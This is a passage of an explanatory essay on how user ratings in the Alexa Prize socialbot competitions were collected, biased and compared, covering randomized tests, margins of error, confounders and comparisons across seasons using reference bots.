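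The researchers thought that agreeable people were probably just more lenient. They acknowledged that agreeable people might instead have had better conversations, and said that someone would need to review the transcripts to find out. Agreeable people might, for instance, follow the bot's suggestions and overlook its mistakes, which would make the conversation go more smoothly. In that case their higher ratings would accurately describe their conversations, and correcting for personality would remove real information.

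### Users who came back

Venkatesh and colleagues looked separately at "frequent users", who had talked to the same socialbot at least twice. Their ratings averaged 2.8, compared with 3.0 for all users. The 3.0 average includes the frequent users, so the gap between them and everyone else must have been larger than 0.2. If frequent users gave a share *f* of all the ratings, the gap was 0.2 / (1 − *f*), which is about 0.27 if they gave a quarter of the ratings and 0.4 if they gave half.

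Frequent users had probably talked to several socialbots, because they could not ask for the same one again. If Alexa chose among fifteen bots with equal probability, a person who chatted five times would have only about an even chance of getting some bot more than once. Their lower ratings could therefore reflect boredom with material they had heard before, stricter standards learned from other bots, or the temperament of people who keep coming back. Comparing each person's first and second ratings could help separate these explanations, but Amazon compared the average ratings of different groups of people.

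Amazon regarded frequent users as better calibrated and considered their ratings alongside everyone else's, hoping to reduce the variability. The MILA team instead discarded any further scores from people who had already rated its bot. It argued that a good first experience might make users more generous the second time, and that returning users might have more free time and more patience with socialbots. Discarding repeat scores also meant that each person counted only once.

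Amazon's figures suggest that frequent users as a whole did not rate too generously, despite the worry that they would. Discarding their ratings, as the MILA team did, is still reasonable for studying how newcomers react to a bot, but anyone studying whether a bot stays enjoyable needs those ratings.

### What random assignment can and cannot fix

Differences between users matter less in comparisons between bots, because Alexa assigned users to bots at random. Bots that ran at the same time received, on average, the same proportions of cheerful people, children and sceptics, so these differences mostly add noise, which shrinks as ratings accumulate. If half of all users were cheerful and gave 1.4 points more than the rest, chance variation in a bot's share of cheerful users would typically move its average by about 0.07 points with 100 ratings and 0.02 with 1,000.

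Users have to be assigned to the different versions of a bot over the same period. Serban and colleagues pointed out that the mix of users varied with the time of day, day of the week and season, so they ran all the versions they wanted to compare at the same time.

Random assignment makes the groups of users alike when the conversations begin. But if the bot affects who stays to rate it, the people who rate bot A may differ from those who rate bot B, so comparing their ratings may not be fair.

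In the mildest case, users' willingness to give a rating depends only on how satisfied they are, and in the same way for every bot. Suppose that, for every bot, 60% of pleased users and 40% of displeased users give a rating. A bot that pleases half its users then has a true mean of 3.0 and an observed mean of 3.3. One that pleases 70% has a true mean of 3.6 and an observed mean of 3.83. The better bot still ranks higher, but the gap between their means shrinks from 0.6 to 0.53.

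The ranking can be wrong if equally displeased users are less likely to rate one bot than another. In the earlier example, two bots each please half their users. If 40% of bot A's displeased users give a rating, and half of every other group does, bot A averages 3.17 and bot B averages 3.0. That false lead of 0.17 is nearly as large as the real difference of 0.21 between Athena's average in the 2021 semifinals (3.62) and the average for all semifinalists (3.41).

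Bots could produce such differences unintentionally. Sounding Board had a routine that told users to say "stop" if they wanted to leave. A displeased user who follows that advice may hear the rating question, while one who isn't told how to leave may walk away without giving a rating.

Researchers can also lose the benefit of random assignment when they choose which conversations to analyse. They can safely exclude users based on something settled before the bot spoke, such as whether they had rated it before. Excluding short conversations is riskier, because the bot influences their length. For example, Juraska and colleagues compared two ways of choosing topics and kept only conversations of at least six turns in which the bot had suggested a topic. Users gave the version that adapted to their interests an average rating of 4.02, and the other 3.85. If the two versions behaved alike up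 to the sixth turn, the length filter removed the same kinds of people from both groups. If they already differed by then, the filter could have left different kinds of people in each group, which could explain part of the 0.17 difference.

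## Comparing two bots by their average ratings

Suppose two bots run in the same weeks and Alexa assigns users to them at random without naming either. If chance can be ruled out, a higher average for one bot supports the conclusion that users who gave a rating scored it higher on the question they were asked. This conclusion applies only to the versions that ran in those weeks. It doesn't establish that the higher-rated bot was more accurate, or that people who never ask for a chat would also prefer it.

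### How far chance can move an average

If Alexa could repeat the same week with a fresh draw of users, the bot's average would come out slightly different each time. The standard error is the standard deviation of those repeated averages. For *n* independent ratings with standard deviation *s*, it is

standard error = *s* / √*n*.

If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, as they did in 2017, the standard error of a bot's average rating is 0.15 with 100 ratings and 0.047 with 1,000. Halving the standard error requires four times as many ratings.

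A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, a distance called the margin. If the ratings were collected many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the average that the bot would get with unlimited ratings from the same kind of users. With 1,000 ratings the margin is 0.09, so an average of 3.50 gives an interval from 3.41 to 3.59. This works even if individual ratings don't follow a bell curve, because averages of several hundred ratings very nearly do.

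Chance affects both bots' averages, and so the gap between them. The standard error of the gap is √(*s*²/*n*₁ + *s*²/*n*₂). With 1,000 ratings for each bot, the gap's margin of error is 0.13, so a lead of 0.10 could easily be chance. The common shortcut of checking whether the two bots' intervals overlap is too strict. Bots with averages of 3.40 and 3.55 have overlapping intervals, yet the gap of 0.15 is larger than its margin. Amazon also allowed for chance when it compared the 2017 bots. In one of its methods, which Venkatesh and colleagues call the "winners circle", a bot counted as level with the two top-rated bots if it was within their 95% error bar.

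Someone planning a comparison needs to know how many ratings to collect. The usual target is 80% power, which means that if the real gap is *d*, four out of five repetitions of the test would find a gap larger than its margin. The number of ratings needed for each bot is

*n* = 2*s*² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²,

where 0.84 is the extra number of standard errors that raises the chance of success from 50% to 80%.

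| Real gap between the bots | Ratings needed per bot | Conversations per bot if half are rated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 140 | about 280 |
| 0.3 | about 400 | about 800 |
| 0.2 | about 900 | about 1,800 |
| 0.1 | about 3,500 | about 7,000 |
| 0.05 | about 14,000 | about 28,000 |

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* reproduces Amazon's figures for the 2017 semifinals, in which the three eventual finalists averaged 3.31 and the other teams 2.81. A few hundred conversations are enough to detect a gap of that size. A team testing whether a new feature helped was usually looking for a much smaller difference.

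### Sampling error among the finalists

Amazon (2018) reported more than 1.7 million conversations with that year's three finalists over 18 weeks. Two of them had qualified on user ratings and the third as a wildcard. If traffic was equal and users rated half the conversations, which is an assumption, each bot received

1,700,000 / (18 × 3 × 2) ≈ 15,700 ratings a week.

The margin for one bot's weekly average would then be about 0.02, and the margin for the gap between two finalists' averages about 0.03. The total may include some semifinal weeks, when eight bots shared the traffic, because the eighteen weeks before the early November final began in early July. But even if eight bots had shared the traffic throughout, the weekly margin for each would have been only 0.04.

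Sampling error was therefore small for finalists, and systematic error mattered more. In the earlier example, missing ratings alone gave one bot a false lead of 0.17, five times the margin of error on the gap between two finalists. More ratings would have made the false lead look more certain without reducing it.

The margins are also somewhat too narrow, because the formula treats every rating as independent. If the same person rates a bot several times, each new rating adds less information than a stranger's would. With *m* ratings per person and a correlation of *ρ* between the same person's ratings, the squared standard error grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Three ratings per person with a correlation of 0.5 would double the squared standard error and widen the margin by 41%. The effect was probably small for the 2021 finalist whose users averaged 1.1 conversations each.

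Repeat users also distort the gap between two bots' averages less than they distort either average. Alexa picked a bot at random for each conversation, so a repeat user who rated generously was as likely to give a high rating to one bot as to the other. However, a conversation with one bot could affect the user's rating of the next. *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a Google Assistant test that compared eight new versions of a bot that talked about animals with an existing one. It avoided carry-over between bots by keeping each user in the same group throughout December 2021 and January 2022. But all of a heavy user's conversations then counted toward a single version, so the correction for repeat users applies in full.

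Ratings from the same day can also rise or fall together. This changes the gap between two bots if the cause affects only one of them, as a faulty update would, but not if it affects both equally, as a holiday might. If such events shift a bot's daily average with a standard deviation of 0.05, then over seven days they add a standard error of 0.05 / √7, or 0.019, however many people rate the bot. For a 2018 finalist, that would nearly double the weekly margin, from 0.023 to 0.044. An analyst can allow for such effects by calculating the gap for each day and measuring how much it varies between days.

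### One team's randomised tests

Teams could compare versions of their own bots in the same way by assigning users to them at random. The MILA team did this three times in the summer of 2017. Its bot, MILABOT, had 22 components that could each propose a reply, and the team wanted to find the best policy for choosing among them. At the start of each conversation, the software picked a policy at random. The team kept only each user's first rating, which also removed the problem of repeat users.

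The first test compared six policies. The winner, which had learned to choose replies in simulated conversations, averaged 3.15, while the other five averaged between 2.74 and 2.86. One of those five had learned directly from ratings that users gave to an earlier version of MILABOT, and the team later tested it against the winner twice more. The gaps and margins in this table are calculated from the intervals that Serban and colleagues report for each policy.

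| Test in 2017 | Ratings per policy | Policy trained in simulation | Policy trained on ratings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July to 6 August | about 200 | 3.15 ± 0.20 | 2.86 ± 0.21 | +0.29 ± 0.29 |
| 6 to 15 August | about 600 | 2.92 ± 0.12 | 3.06 ± 0.12 | −0.14 ± 0.17 |
| 15 to 21 August | about 300 | 3.06 ± 0.17 | 3.03 ± 0.18 | +0.03 ± 0.25 |

The bot that won the first comparison lost the second and narrowly won the third. The team described the bot's lead in the first comparison as significant, but used a one-tailed test, which considers only a lead in the expected direction and so counts smaller leads as significant. By the usual two-sided standard, the lead was no larger than its margin of error.

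The simulation-trained policy also had the highest average rating of the six. If all six had been equally good, the top one would still have scored about 0.14 above their common average by chance. The simulation-trained policy scored 0.28 above it, so luck could explain a good part of its lead. With 200 ratings per policy, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap was at least 0.42. Tests this small miss many real differences, and the differences they do find tend to look larger than they are.

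Because each test assigned users at random, the three gaps can be combined. Weighting the more precise tests more heavily gives an overall gap of −0.01 ± 0.13, which is no evidence that either policy was better. The team suggested that the results changed because its audience included fewer children as the school year began, and adults might be less tolerant of the riskier replies that the simulation-trained policy tended to choose. The three gaps do differ slightly more than chance would usually produce, so this explanation may be right. But the team acknowledged that the tests might have been too small to distinguish the policies.

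The paper's summary compares the bot's score of 3.15 with the semifinal average of 2.92 for all teams. The same policy's average over all three tests, weighted by the number of ratings, was about 3.00. This is a fairer estimate because it includes the two tests the team ran after picking the winner.

Tests with a few recruited people need even more caution. *Alquist 5.0* (Kobza, Čuhel and colleagues, 2023) describes the bot that Czech Technical University entered in the last competition. The team retrained an existing language model, BlenderBot 3, and asked five people to hold 20 long conversations each and score them from 1 to 5. The average score for overall feel rose from 2.40 to 2.61, which the team considered much better. That rise of 0.21 is smaller than the margin of error, which would be 0.28 even if each version had 100 conversations and the standard deviation was only 1.0. The rise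 of 0.42 in the score for engagingness is better evidence of improvement. Both results depend on the tastes of five people, so they are weak evidence of how the public would have reacted.

### Comparisons without random assignment

The MILABOT tests also show that comparing a bot's ratings before and after a change can mislead. Between the first and second tests, the team made small improvements to the opening questions and profanity filter used with both policies. The average rating of the ratings-trained policy then rose by 0.20, while that of the simulation-trained policy fell by 0.23, so the improvements could look helpful or harmful depending on which policy was examined. Chance and changes in the audience probably contributed to both shifts, and neither shift isolates the effect of the improvements.

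The same problem arises in measuring teams' progress during a season. Ram and colleagues report that the three 2017 finalists raised their average rating from 2.77 to 3.45 over the competition. That rise is much too large to be sampling error, and the teams worked hard on their bots, so much of it was probably real improvement. But the audience and Amazon's messages to users also changed over those months, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of those changes from the effect of better bots.

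Another weak design is to group conversations afterwards by whether a feature appeared in them and compare the groups' ratings. In *THAURUS*, Estecha-Garitagoitia, Rodríguez-Cantelar and colleagues describe a 2023 bot from the Technical University of Madrid and compare its ratings this way for three features. They call two of these comparisons A/B tests, a term that usually means an experiment with random assignment.

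| Feature | Period in 2023 | Average with it | Average without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted opening that asked for the user's name and interests | March to May | 3.11 | 2.94 | 0.17 |
| Module for toxic or sensitive remarks | April to May | 3.328 | 2.949 | 0.379 |
| Imitation of a cartoon character's voice | 18 May to 18 June | 3.21 | 3.08 | 0.13 |

The second feature has the largest gap. Many bots changed the subject when a user said something offensive, but Thaurus could encourage the user to go on without giving its own opinion, as the 1960s chatbot ELIZA did. The standard deviations were 1.415 with the module and 1.545 without it, so about 120 ratings in each group would make the gap larger than its margin of error. The team collected data for two months and probably had more ratings than that, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

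Differences between the users are a much more likely explanation. The module could appear only if someone made a sensitive remark, and longer conversations gave more chances for that. In the first MILABOT test, conversations of 40 or more utterances scored 0.4 to 0.7 points higher than those of 10 to 19 utterances under every policy. If Thaurus's users behaved similarly, the module would have looked good partly because it appeared in longer conversations. But MILABOT's shortest conversations also scored fairly well, so ratings did not simply rise with length.

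The module may also have had unusually dissatisfied users, since Stanford's *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020) found that conversations in which users said offensive things had lower ratings. In that case, its real benefit could be larger than 0.379. The two biases point in opposite directions and nobody measured either, so we can't tell from the gap how much the module helped, or whether it helped at all.

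A fair test would have been easy to build. Each time the software detected a remark that should trigger the module, it could have used or skipped the module at random, and the team could have compared the ratings of the two groups. Both groups would then consist of people who had made such a remark at a similar point in the conversation. If the real effect was as large as 0.379, about 250 ratings in each group would have given 80% power. Stanford's team also looked at a more direct outcome, whether the user made another offensive remark in the same conversation, which depends less on the other things that affect a rating.

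The ratings gap for the scripted opening has a different weakness. The software tried the opening first in every conversation and used other components if it failed. Conversations without it therefore probably took place before the team installed it or when something had gone wrong. In the second case, the gap would include the effect of the software failure on ratings.

The bot could use the imitated voice as part of its normal routine or after signs that the user was bored. For conversations without the voice, the team gives a margin of only 0.006. With a standard deviation of 1.5, a margin that small would require about 240,000 ratings in a month, more than three times the estimated monthly number for a finalist in 2018. The team may have counted each turn of a conversation as a separate rating, which would make the average look far more precise than it was.

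### Topics and devices

Conversations on some topics consistently received higher ratings than those on others. After the 2017 semifinals, conversations about science and technology averaged 3.60, travel 3.51, films and television 3.48, education 3.03, shopping 2.63 and the arts 2.14, according to Ram and colleagues. A bot's overall average weights its average for each topic by that topic's share of its conversations, so it depends on what people talked about as well as how well the bot handled it.

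Suppose two bots both average 3.60 on science and 2.14 on the arts, and talk about nothing else. If science makes up 80% of the first bot's conversations and 50% of the second's, their overall averages are

(0.8 × 3.60) + (0.2 × 2.14) ≈ 3.31 and (0.5 × 3.60) + (0.5 × 2.14) = 2.87.

The first bot's average rating is 0.44 higher, although the two bots are equally good on each topic. Applying the same topic shares to both bots, a method called standardisation, removes the gap.

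Whether an analyst should remove the effect of topic on ratings depends on who chose the topic. If a user asks to discuss politics before any bot has spoken, random assignment gives each bot about the same share of such requests, so standardising by topic only reduces noise. But if the bot steers the user from politics to pets, the change of subject is part of what the bot does, so removing its effect would hide one of the reasons people liked that bot.

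Steering the conversation counts as quality if the question is which bot users preferred. People value this skill in each other, and it can make a bot more reliable. The MILA team mentions a rival that opened by offering news, sports or politics, and points out that recognising one of a few expected words is much easier than transcribing an open-ended answer. But steering is a confounder if the question is which bot can hold a conversation on whatever the user raises, which was closer to the competition's aim, because a bot could raise its average by avoiding everything it handled badly.

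Comparing the bots within one topic does not fully solve this. If one bot steers most users away from politics, only those who insist on the topic will still discuss it, and they may be easier or harder to please than the users who discuss politics with the other bot. A cleaner test would be to assign the opening topic at random and count every conversation under that topic, even if the user or the bot later changed the subject.

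Average ratings by topic may partly reflect who the users were. With MILABOT's two best policies, conversations in which the bot asked about news or politics averaged 2.91, and those in which it asked about animals, food or films averaged 3.17. The team judged from the transcripts that many users were children or teenagers. It thought this was a more likely reason for the gap than the bot being worse at current affairs, because nine of the bot's components drew on political or news material. If the team was right, a bot that talked about pets would do well with that audience but might lose its advantage with another.

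The mix of devices affects an average rating in the same way as the mix of topics. In the test of Thaurus's imitated voice, people without a screen gave conversations an average of 3.38 with the voice and 3.16 without it, while people with a screen gave 2.95 and 2.91. The overall averages imply that about 40% of the ratings with the voice came from devices with screens, compared with about a third of those without it. If the share had been a third in both cases, the gap between the overall averages would have been about 0.16 instead of 0.13, because fewer of the voice's ratings would have come from people with screens, who gave lower ratings.

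This matters for any feature that needs a screen, such as the animated character in Alquist 5.0. If the team compared ratings of conversations that showed the character with ratings of all the others, any difference could come from the device instead of the character. Counting only devices with screens would not be enough, because the character disappeared during scripted passages and changes of topic, so its time on screen depended on how the conversation went. To measure its effect, the team could hide it from a random half of the users with screens.

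### What an average leaves out

Averaging ratings treats the steps between stars as equal, and two bots can have the same average even if users experienced them very differently.

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot C | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% | 3.4 |
| Bot D | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 3.4 |

Bot C is acceptable to everyone, while Bot D delights most people and fails the rest. If the step from four stars to five counts double, so that five stars are worth 6 points, Bot D's mean rises to 4.0 and Bot C's stays at 3.4. If the step from one star to two counts double instead, so that one star is worth 0, Bot D's mean falls to 3.0, below Bot C's. The ranking therefore depends on how far apart the stars are assumed to be, which the ratings don't measure.

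The ranking of two bots by average rating stays the same under any spacing between star levels if one bot has at least as large a share of ratings as the other at two stars or more, three or more, four or more, and five. Bot D has the larger share of five-star ratings but the smaller share at two stars or more, so neither bot meets this condition. Checking it requires the full distribution of ratings, not just the mean and standard deviation.

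Real socialbots' ratings were somewhat like Bot D's. The standard deviation in 2017 was 1.5, compared with the 1.41 it would have been if users had given each of the five scores equally often. For whole-number ratings to have a standard deviation that large, roughly two-fifths or more must be ones and fives. The figures for Thaurus without its module for sensitive remarks imply that at least 46% of its ratings were ones and fives. An average of about 3 therefore did not mean that a typical user rated the conversation 3.

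Reporting the share of users who gave each score would add one line to a paper and show whether a bot improved by failing less often or by pleasing more people. These call for different work from its developers, since fixing crashes and misunderstandings might reduce one-star ratings, while better conversation might increase five-star ratings. The shares also have margins of error. With 1,000 ratings, a share of 40% has a margin of three percentage points.

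Even the full distribution of ratings doesn't fully capture users' preferences. In five studies, Venkatesh and colleagues asked people to rate conversations with three socialbots from 1 to 5. People sometimes gave several bots the same score but still had a clear order of preference among them.

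## Comparing ratings from different years

Random assignment makes a comparison fair only between bots that run at the same time, because those bots draw their users from the same pool. If average ratings differ between two seasons, the users, devices or rules may have changed as well as the bots.

### The published averages

The published figures cover different periods. A semifinal mean covers several weeks, while the top seven-day average is for one bot at the end of the public ratings, before the final.

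| Season | Semifinals | Bots | Semifinal mean, all bots | Highest semifinal mean of any bot | Top seven-day average before the final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 July to 15 August | 15 | 2.87 | – | – |
| 2018 | 2 July to 15 August | 8 | 3.19 | 3.41 | – |
| 2020 | 20 March to 29 April | 9 | 3.47 | 3.70 | 3.71 |
| 2021 | 4 May to 25 June | 8 | 3.41 | – | 3.56 |
| 2023 | 8 May to 23 June | 9 | – | – | 3.50 |

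Ram et al. report the 2017 figure, and Gabriel et al. report the 2018 and 2020 figures. The later seven-day averages come from Hu et al. and Johnston et al., and the 2021 semifinal mean comes from the Santa Cruz team.

Comparing figures from different columns is misleading. The 3.47 for 2020 is a mean over nine bots, and the 3.50 for 2023 is the leading bot's average for one week. The 2023 figure is higher, although the top seven-day average fell by 0.21 between those seasons.

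The top seven-day average, 3.56, must be the highest in the last week of public ratings rather than the highest of any week in the season, unless it counts different conversations from the semifinal averages. Santa Cruz's Athena averaged 3.62 over the 2021 semifinals, so it must have had a week above 3.56.

The size of the gain from 2017 to 2018 depends on which period of 2017 is used. The average rating for all fifteen bots in 2017 was 2.87 "by the end of the semifinal phase", and the MILA team's figure for the semifinals is 2.92. Venkatesh and colleagues report that the average for all the bots had reached 3.16 before the final in November. The 2018 semifinal average of 3.19 is 0.32 higher than the 2.87 and 0.03 higher than the 3.16.

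Heriot-Watt University's bot illustrates the same problem. *Alana* (2017) gives the bot's average rating as 3.12 over the 2017 semifinals, 3.3 in their last week and 3.52 on its best day in October. *Alana v2* (Cercas Curry, Papaioannou and colleagues) reports that the next year's bot averaged 3.4 over the whole semifinals. That is 0.28 higher than the 2017 bot's average for the same stage, but 0.12 lower than its average on its best day.

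Judges gave the scores in the finals, so those scores do not belong in this series of user ratings. The winner's score was 3.17 in 2017 and, according to Amazon's announcement, 3.1 in 2018, a slight fall in a year when the public's ratings rose.

### What changed besides the bots

Many of the fifteen bots in 2017 were weak. The three finalists averaged 3.31 in the semifinals and the other twelve teams averaged 2.81, which gives an overall mean of 2.91. If Amazon had kept only the finalists and five other teams, and those five had averaged 2.81, the mean would have risen to 3.00 without any bot improving. In 2020 and 2021, Amazon eliminated one team before the semifinals. If the team eliminated in 2020 had stayed in and averaged 2.9, that year's mean would have been 3.41 instead of 3.47.

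The time teams had to learn from the public before the semifinals also varied by year: about eight weeks in 2017, seven in 2018, sixteen in 2020, fifteen in 2021 and nine in 2023. The longer period may have made the 2020 bots better without any advance in technology.

Some of the improvement came from Amazon. According to Ram and colleagues, errors in its speech recognition fell by nearly a third during the 2017 season. Khatri and colleagues report that the word error rate was 30% lower in 2018 than at the end of 2017. More accurate transcripts can improve a bot's answers without any change to its software. From 2018 Amazon also gave teams CoBot, a toolkit of ready-made components that let new teams build a basic bot in weeks instead of months.

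In 2017, some teams added games and quizzes to get higher ratings and longer conversations. Amazon told them to stop and banned the practice in 2018, so comparing 2018 ratings with those from late 2017 may understate how much the conversation itself improved.

Changes in the audience are harder to account for. The 2017 and 2018 semifinals took place during the American summer holidays, while the 2020 semifinals began in March, as the COVID-19 pandemic was closing schools and offices. People stuck at home may have given higher ratings because they were grateful for company, or lower ones because they were anxious and short-tempered, and it is impossible to tell from the averages which effect was larger. Amazon's promotions could also have brought in a different mix of newcomers each year.

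Gabriel and colleagues checked some groups of users separately. Between the 2018 and 2020 semifinals, ratings rose by 8.8% overall, by 8.4% among repeat users and by 6.8% in the longest conversations. A shift in the balance between newcomers and repeat users therefore cannot explain most of the rise, though a change that affected everyone, such as the pandemic, could.

Conditions had changed again by 2023. The new official request, "open Alexa Prize", probably brought in more people who knew what they were asking for. During the semifinals, Amazon began advertising the competition on the home screens of Alexa devices, and traffic from devices with screens grew to almost half of the total. Amazon cut back the advertising as the final approached, to leave users for its other competitions. After the semifinals, users could also give ratings by touch.

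Users in later years had also used more chatbots. Khatri and colleagues named rising expectations as a possible confounder as early as 2018. If users become harder to please, a bot may improve without its average rating going up.

### An old winner among new bots

To compare ratings across years, Amazon kept an earlier winner running alongside the new bots under the same conditions. It first did this during the 2018 finals period, when it refreshed the data of Sounding Board, the 2017 winner, and sent it a small amount of traffic. All three 2018 finalists were rated higher than Sounding Board, the best of them by more than 5%.

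In 2020 Amazon repeated the exercise with Gunrock, the 2018 winner, which it called the reference socialbot. Amazon again sent the bot a small share of users and updated its data sources, since recommending two-year-old films as new would have made the other bots look better by comparison. The updated Gunrock therefore differed slightly from the 2018 winner, but every bot in the comparison used the same speech recognition, and users rated them all during the pandemic by answering the same question.

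Over the full 2020 semifinals, three of the five finalists had higher ratings than the reference bot. Gabriel and colleagues report that all five did in the full week ending around 4 June, after the competition had closed. The reference bot averaged 3.56 that week and the finalists between 3.56 and 3.73, so the lowest-rated finalist must have led by less than 0.01.

The finalist with 3.73 was apparently developed from the reference bot. *Gunrock 2.0* (2020) describes a bot that the University of California, Davis, built on its 2018 winner, and reports the same average, 3.73, for 29 May to 4 June. If this bot was the leading finalist, the gap of 0.17 is roughly what the university gained by developing its own design further.

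The uncertainty in the finalist's 0.17 lead depends on how many ratings the reference bot received. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the finalist has plenty of them, 1,000 ratings for the reference bot would give the lead a margin of error of about 0.1. With 300, the margin would be about 0.17, as large as the lead.

Annotators also graded individual replies from "poor" (1) to "excellent" (5). An excellent reply had to be accurate, complete and hard to identify as a machine's. The reference bot, which had won two years before, averaged 2.88. During the semifinals, the five finalists averaged 2.96, 2.94, 2.90, 2.78 and 2.74. Their combined average was 2.86, so by this measure they were on average no better than the reference bot.

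This does not contradict the June ratings, because the finalists had more than a month to improve after the semifinals. Users may also have valued things the annotators did not grade. For example, *Emora* (Finch, Finch and colleagues, 2020) describes a bot designed to feel more like "a caring friend" than an information desk. The bot talked about users' own lives, and an annotator checking replies for accuracy might give little credit for that.

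The annotators found a clearer difference between the best 2020 bot and the reference bot. They put 17.1% of the 2020 bot's replies in the two lowest classes, compared with 22.5% of the reference bot's. The 2020 bot also had a lower response error rate.

The reference bot also devoted more of its conversations to films, 37% compared with 5% to 20% for the finalists. Refreshing its data could update the films it discussed but could not add a new subject. Emora had a routine about COVID-19 that could lead into the user's experience of remote schooling, which was probably an advantage in the spring of 2020.

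### How much of the rise belonged to the bots

The highest semifinal mean rose from 3.41 in 2018 to 3.70 in 2020, a gain of 0.29. In the shared week, the best finalist scored 0.17 higher than the reference bot. These figures do not necessarily mean that better bots account for 0.17 of the gain and changed conditions for the remaining 0.12.

That subtraction assumes, first, that the bot with 3.41 was the reference bot. Gabriel and colleagues do not name the bot with that rating. Heriot-Watt's Alana, which also reached the 2018 final, averaged 3.4 over the same semifinals, and 3.41 rounds to 3.4. The top-rated bot may therefore have been Alana, or it may have been Gunrock, just ahead of Alana.

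Even if the 3.41 rating was Gunrock's, the bot that Amazon ran in 2020 was probably better than the one users rated in the 2018 semifinals. Teams could keep improving their bots after the semifinals, according to Amazon's *Introduction to Alexa Prize 2018 Proceedings*. *Gunrock* (Yu, Cohn and colleagues, 2019) reports an average rating of 3.65 between 5 January and 5 March 2019, when the team made no other changes to the code. That average covers 34,432 conversations and excludes those with fewer than three user turns.

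If Gunrock averaged 3.41 in the summer of 2018, its rating had risen by 0.24 to 3.65 by early 2019. By June 2020 it had fallen by 0.09 to 3.56. The rise could come from the team's work, a change in the audience, or leaving out very short conversations. The fall could come from stricter users or from including the short conversations again. Both changes are about as large as the effects that subtracting one average from another is supposed to measure.

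The two gaps also cover different periods. The 0.29 gap compares a summer with a spring, averaged over about six weeks each, while the 0.17 gap comes from one week in June. Together they suggest that the raw rise in ratings overstates how much the best bots improved, but they are not enough to estimate by how much.

The shared-week comparison is still the better evidence. It suggests that in 2020 the best bot was somewhat more popular than the 2018 winner, and the weakest finalist was about as popular as that winner. If the top-rated bot of 2018 was also that year's winner, the leads from the two reference runs can be combined by multiplying. A lead of 5% in 2018 and another of 4.8% in 2020 would put the best bot of 2020 about 10% above the 2017 winner. The mean rating of all semifinal bots rose by 21% over the same period, partly because there were fewer weak bots.

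### The fall in 2021

In the first week of the 2021 season, ratings were 37% higher than in the first week of the previous season. Hu and colleagues attribute the increase to a language model that Amazon had trained on earlier socialbot conversations and offered to every team. But by the end of the semifinals, ratings were 4.1% lower than a year earlier.

Amazon again ran the previous winner, Emora, for comparison. Emora had averaged 3.61 over the last seven days of the 2020 semifinals. In 2021 its rating was 9.7% lower, or about 3.26.

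The 2020 finalists as a group also averaged 3.61 in the last week of their semifinals. The 2021 finalists' average was 4.1% lower, at about 3.46. That is about 0.15 below the 2020 finalists but about 0.20 above Emora, which had matched the average finalist a year earlier. Judging by the raw averages, the bots seem to have got worse, although the comparison with Emora suggests that they improved.

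Whether the 2021 finalists were better than those of 2020 depends on why Emora's rating fell by 0.35. Hu and colleagues thought that users probably expected more, but also noted that nobody had updated the bot's knowledge, although Amazon had done so for the earlier reference bots. A bot that still talked about the first spring of the pandemic, or about the films of 2019, would have seemed out of date. The 2021 finalists were better if changes in users and conditions lowered everyone's ratings by more than 0.15, but worse if most of Emora's fall was due to its age.

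Amazon could have separated these effects by running two copies of Emora, one with refreshed data and one without. The difference between their ratings would have measured the effect of outdated knowledge, and the change in the refreshed copy's rating since 2020 would have come closer to measuring the effect of changes in users and conditions.

Other evidence suggests that the bots did get worse. Annotators gave the finalists' replies an average of 2.46 after the 2021 semifinals. Hu and colleagues compare this with 2.88 the year before, but Gabriel and colleagues give that figure for the reference bot. The finalists averaged 2.86 that year, so the fall is nearly the same. The public's expectations cannot have lowered these grades directly, though the annotators may have become stricter. Grading Emora's replies again in 2021 would have tested whether they had.

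The timing also suggests that changing public expectations did not cause the decline. Ratings started high, levelled off early in the semifinals and then fell, while expectations would more likely change over months or years. Several returning teams had also replaced methods that worked with ones they wanted to study. Emory's team was trying to build a formal representation of what users meant, which covered less of what users said. Czech Technical University relied less on its scripted conversations so that it could experiment with language models.

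These teams took the kind of risks a research competition is meant to encourage, and Czech Technical University won the final. But ratings tend to be lower in a season when teams take more risks, even if the field is learning more. Ratings in 2021 were most likely lower because the bots became less reliable and users became somewhat harder to please. The ratings cannot show how much each contributed.

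### Larger language models in 2023

By 2023 all nine teams were using much larger language models in their bots. Amazon offered one with 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and teams also used openly available models such as Vicuna and Falcon. Yet the top seven-day average rating before the final was 3.50, slightly below the 3.56 of 2021 and well below the 3.71 of 2020.

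New teams had the hardest start, averaging 0.3 lower at the beginning of the public phase than the new teams of 2021. Johnston and colleagues attribute this to the work of integrating the models. The new teams caught up with the 2021 average before the semifinals. Users' expectations are unlikely to have dropped within those nine weeks, so the recovery probably came from better bots. But expectations may still have lowered every 2023 rating, in which case the new teams of 2023 already had better bots than those of 2021 when their averages were equal.

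GauchoChat, the eventual winner, shows why a language model alone was not enough. Its team found that Vicuna answered users but did not take the lead when they ran out of things to say. The team trained a second model to choose among twenty instructions, such as sharing a personal fact, and the bot's three-day average rating rose by about 0.5. After the team added a way to detect boredom and change the subject, the average rose by another 0.3 to 0.4. Other changes during those days may have contributed to these gains, but the gains are large compared with the differences between seasons.

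Larger models also took longer to reply, and pauses are harder to tolerate in speech than on a screen. Johnston and colleagues consider delay a critical factor in users' ratings. Stanford's team tried to reduce it by guessing what the user might say next and preparing replies while the user was still talking. A team could have measured the effect of delay on ratings by adding a second of silence to a random share of conversations, but a comparison between seasons can't separate this effect from those of other changes in the models.

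Johnston and colleagues favor the explanation that ratings fell because publicly available language models had raised users' expectations. The timing fits, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two competitions. But over the same period, replies became slower, the opening request changed, more users had screens, and teams were designing for a final held on screens. All of these changes affected the 2023 averages, and Johnston and colleagues report no reference bot that could help separate their effects.

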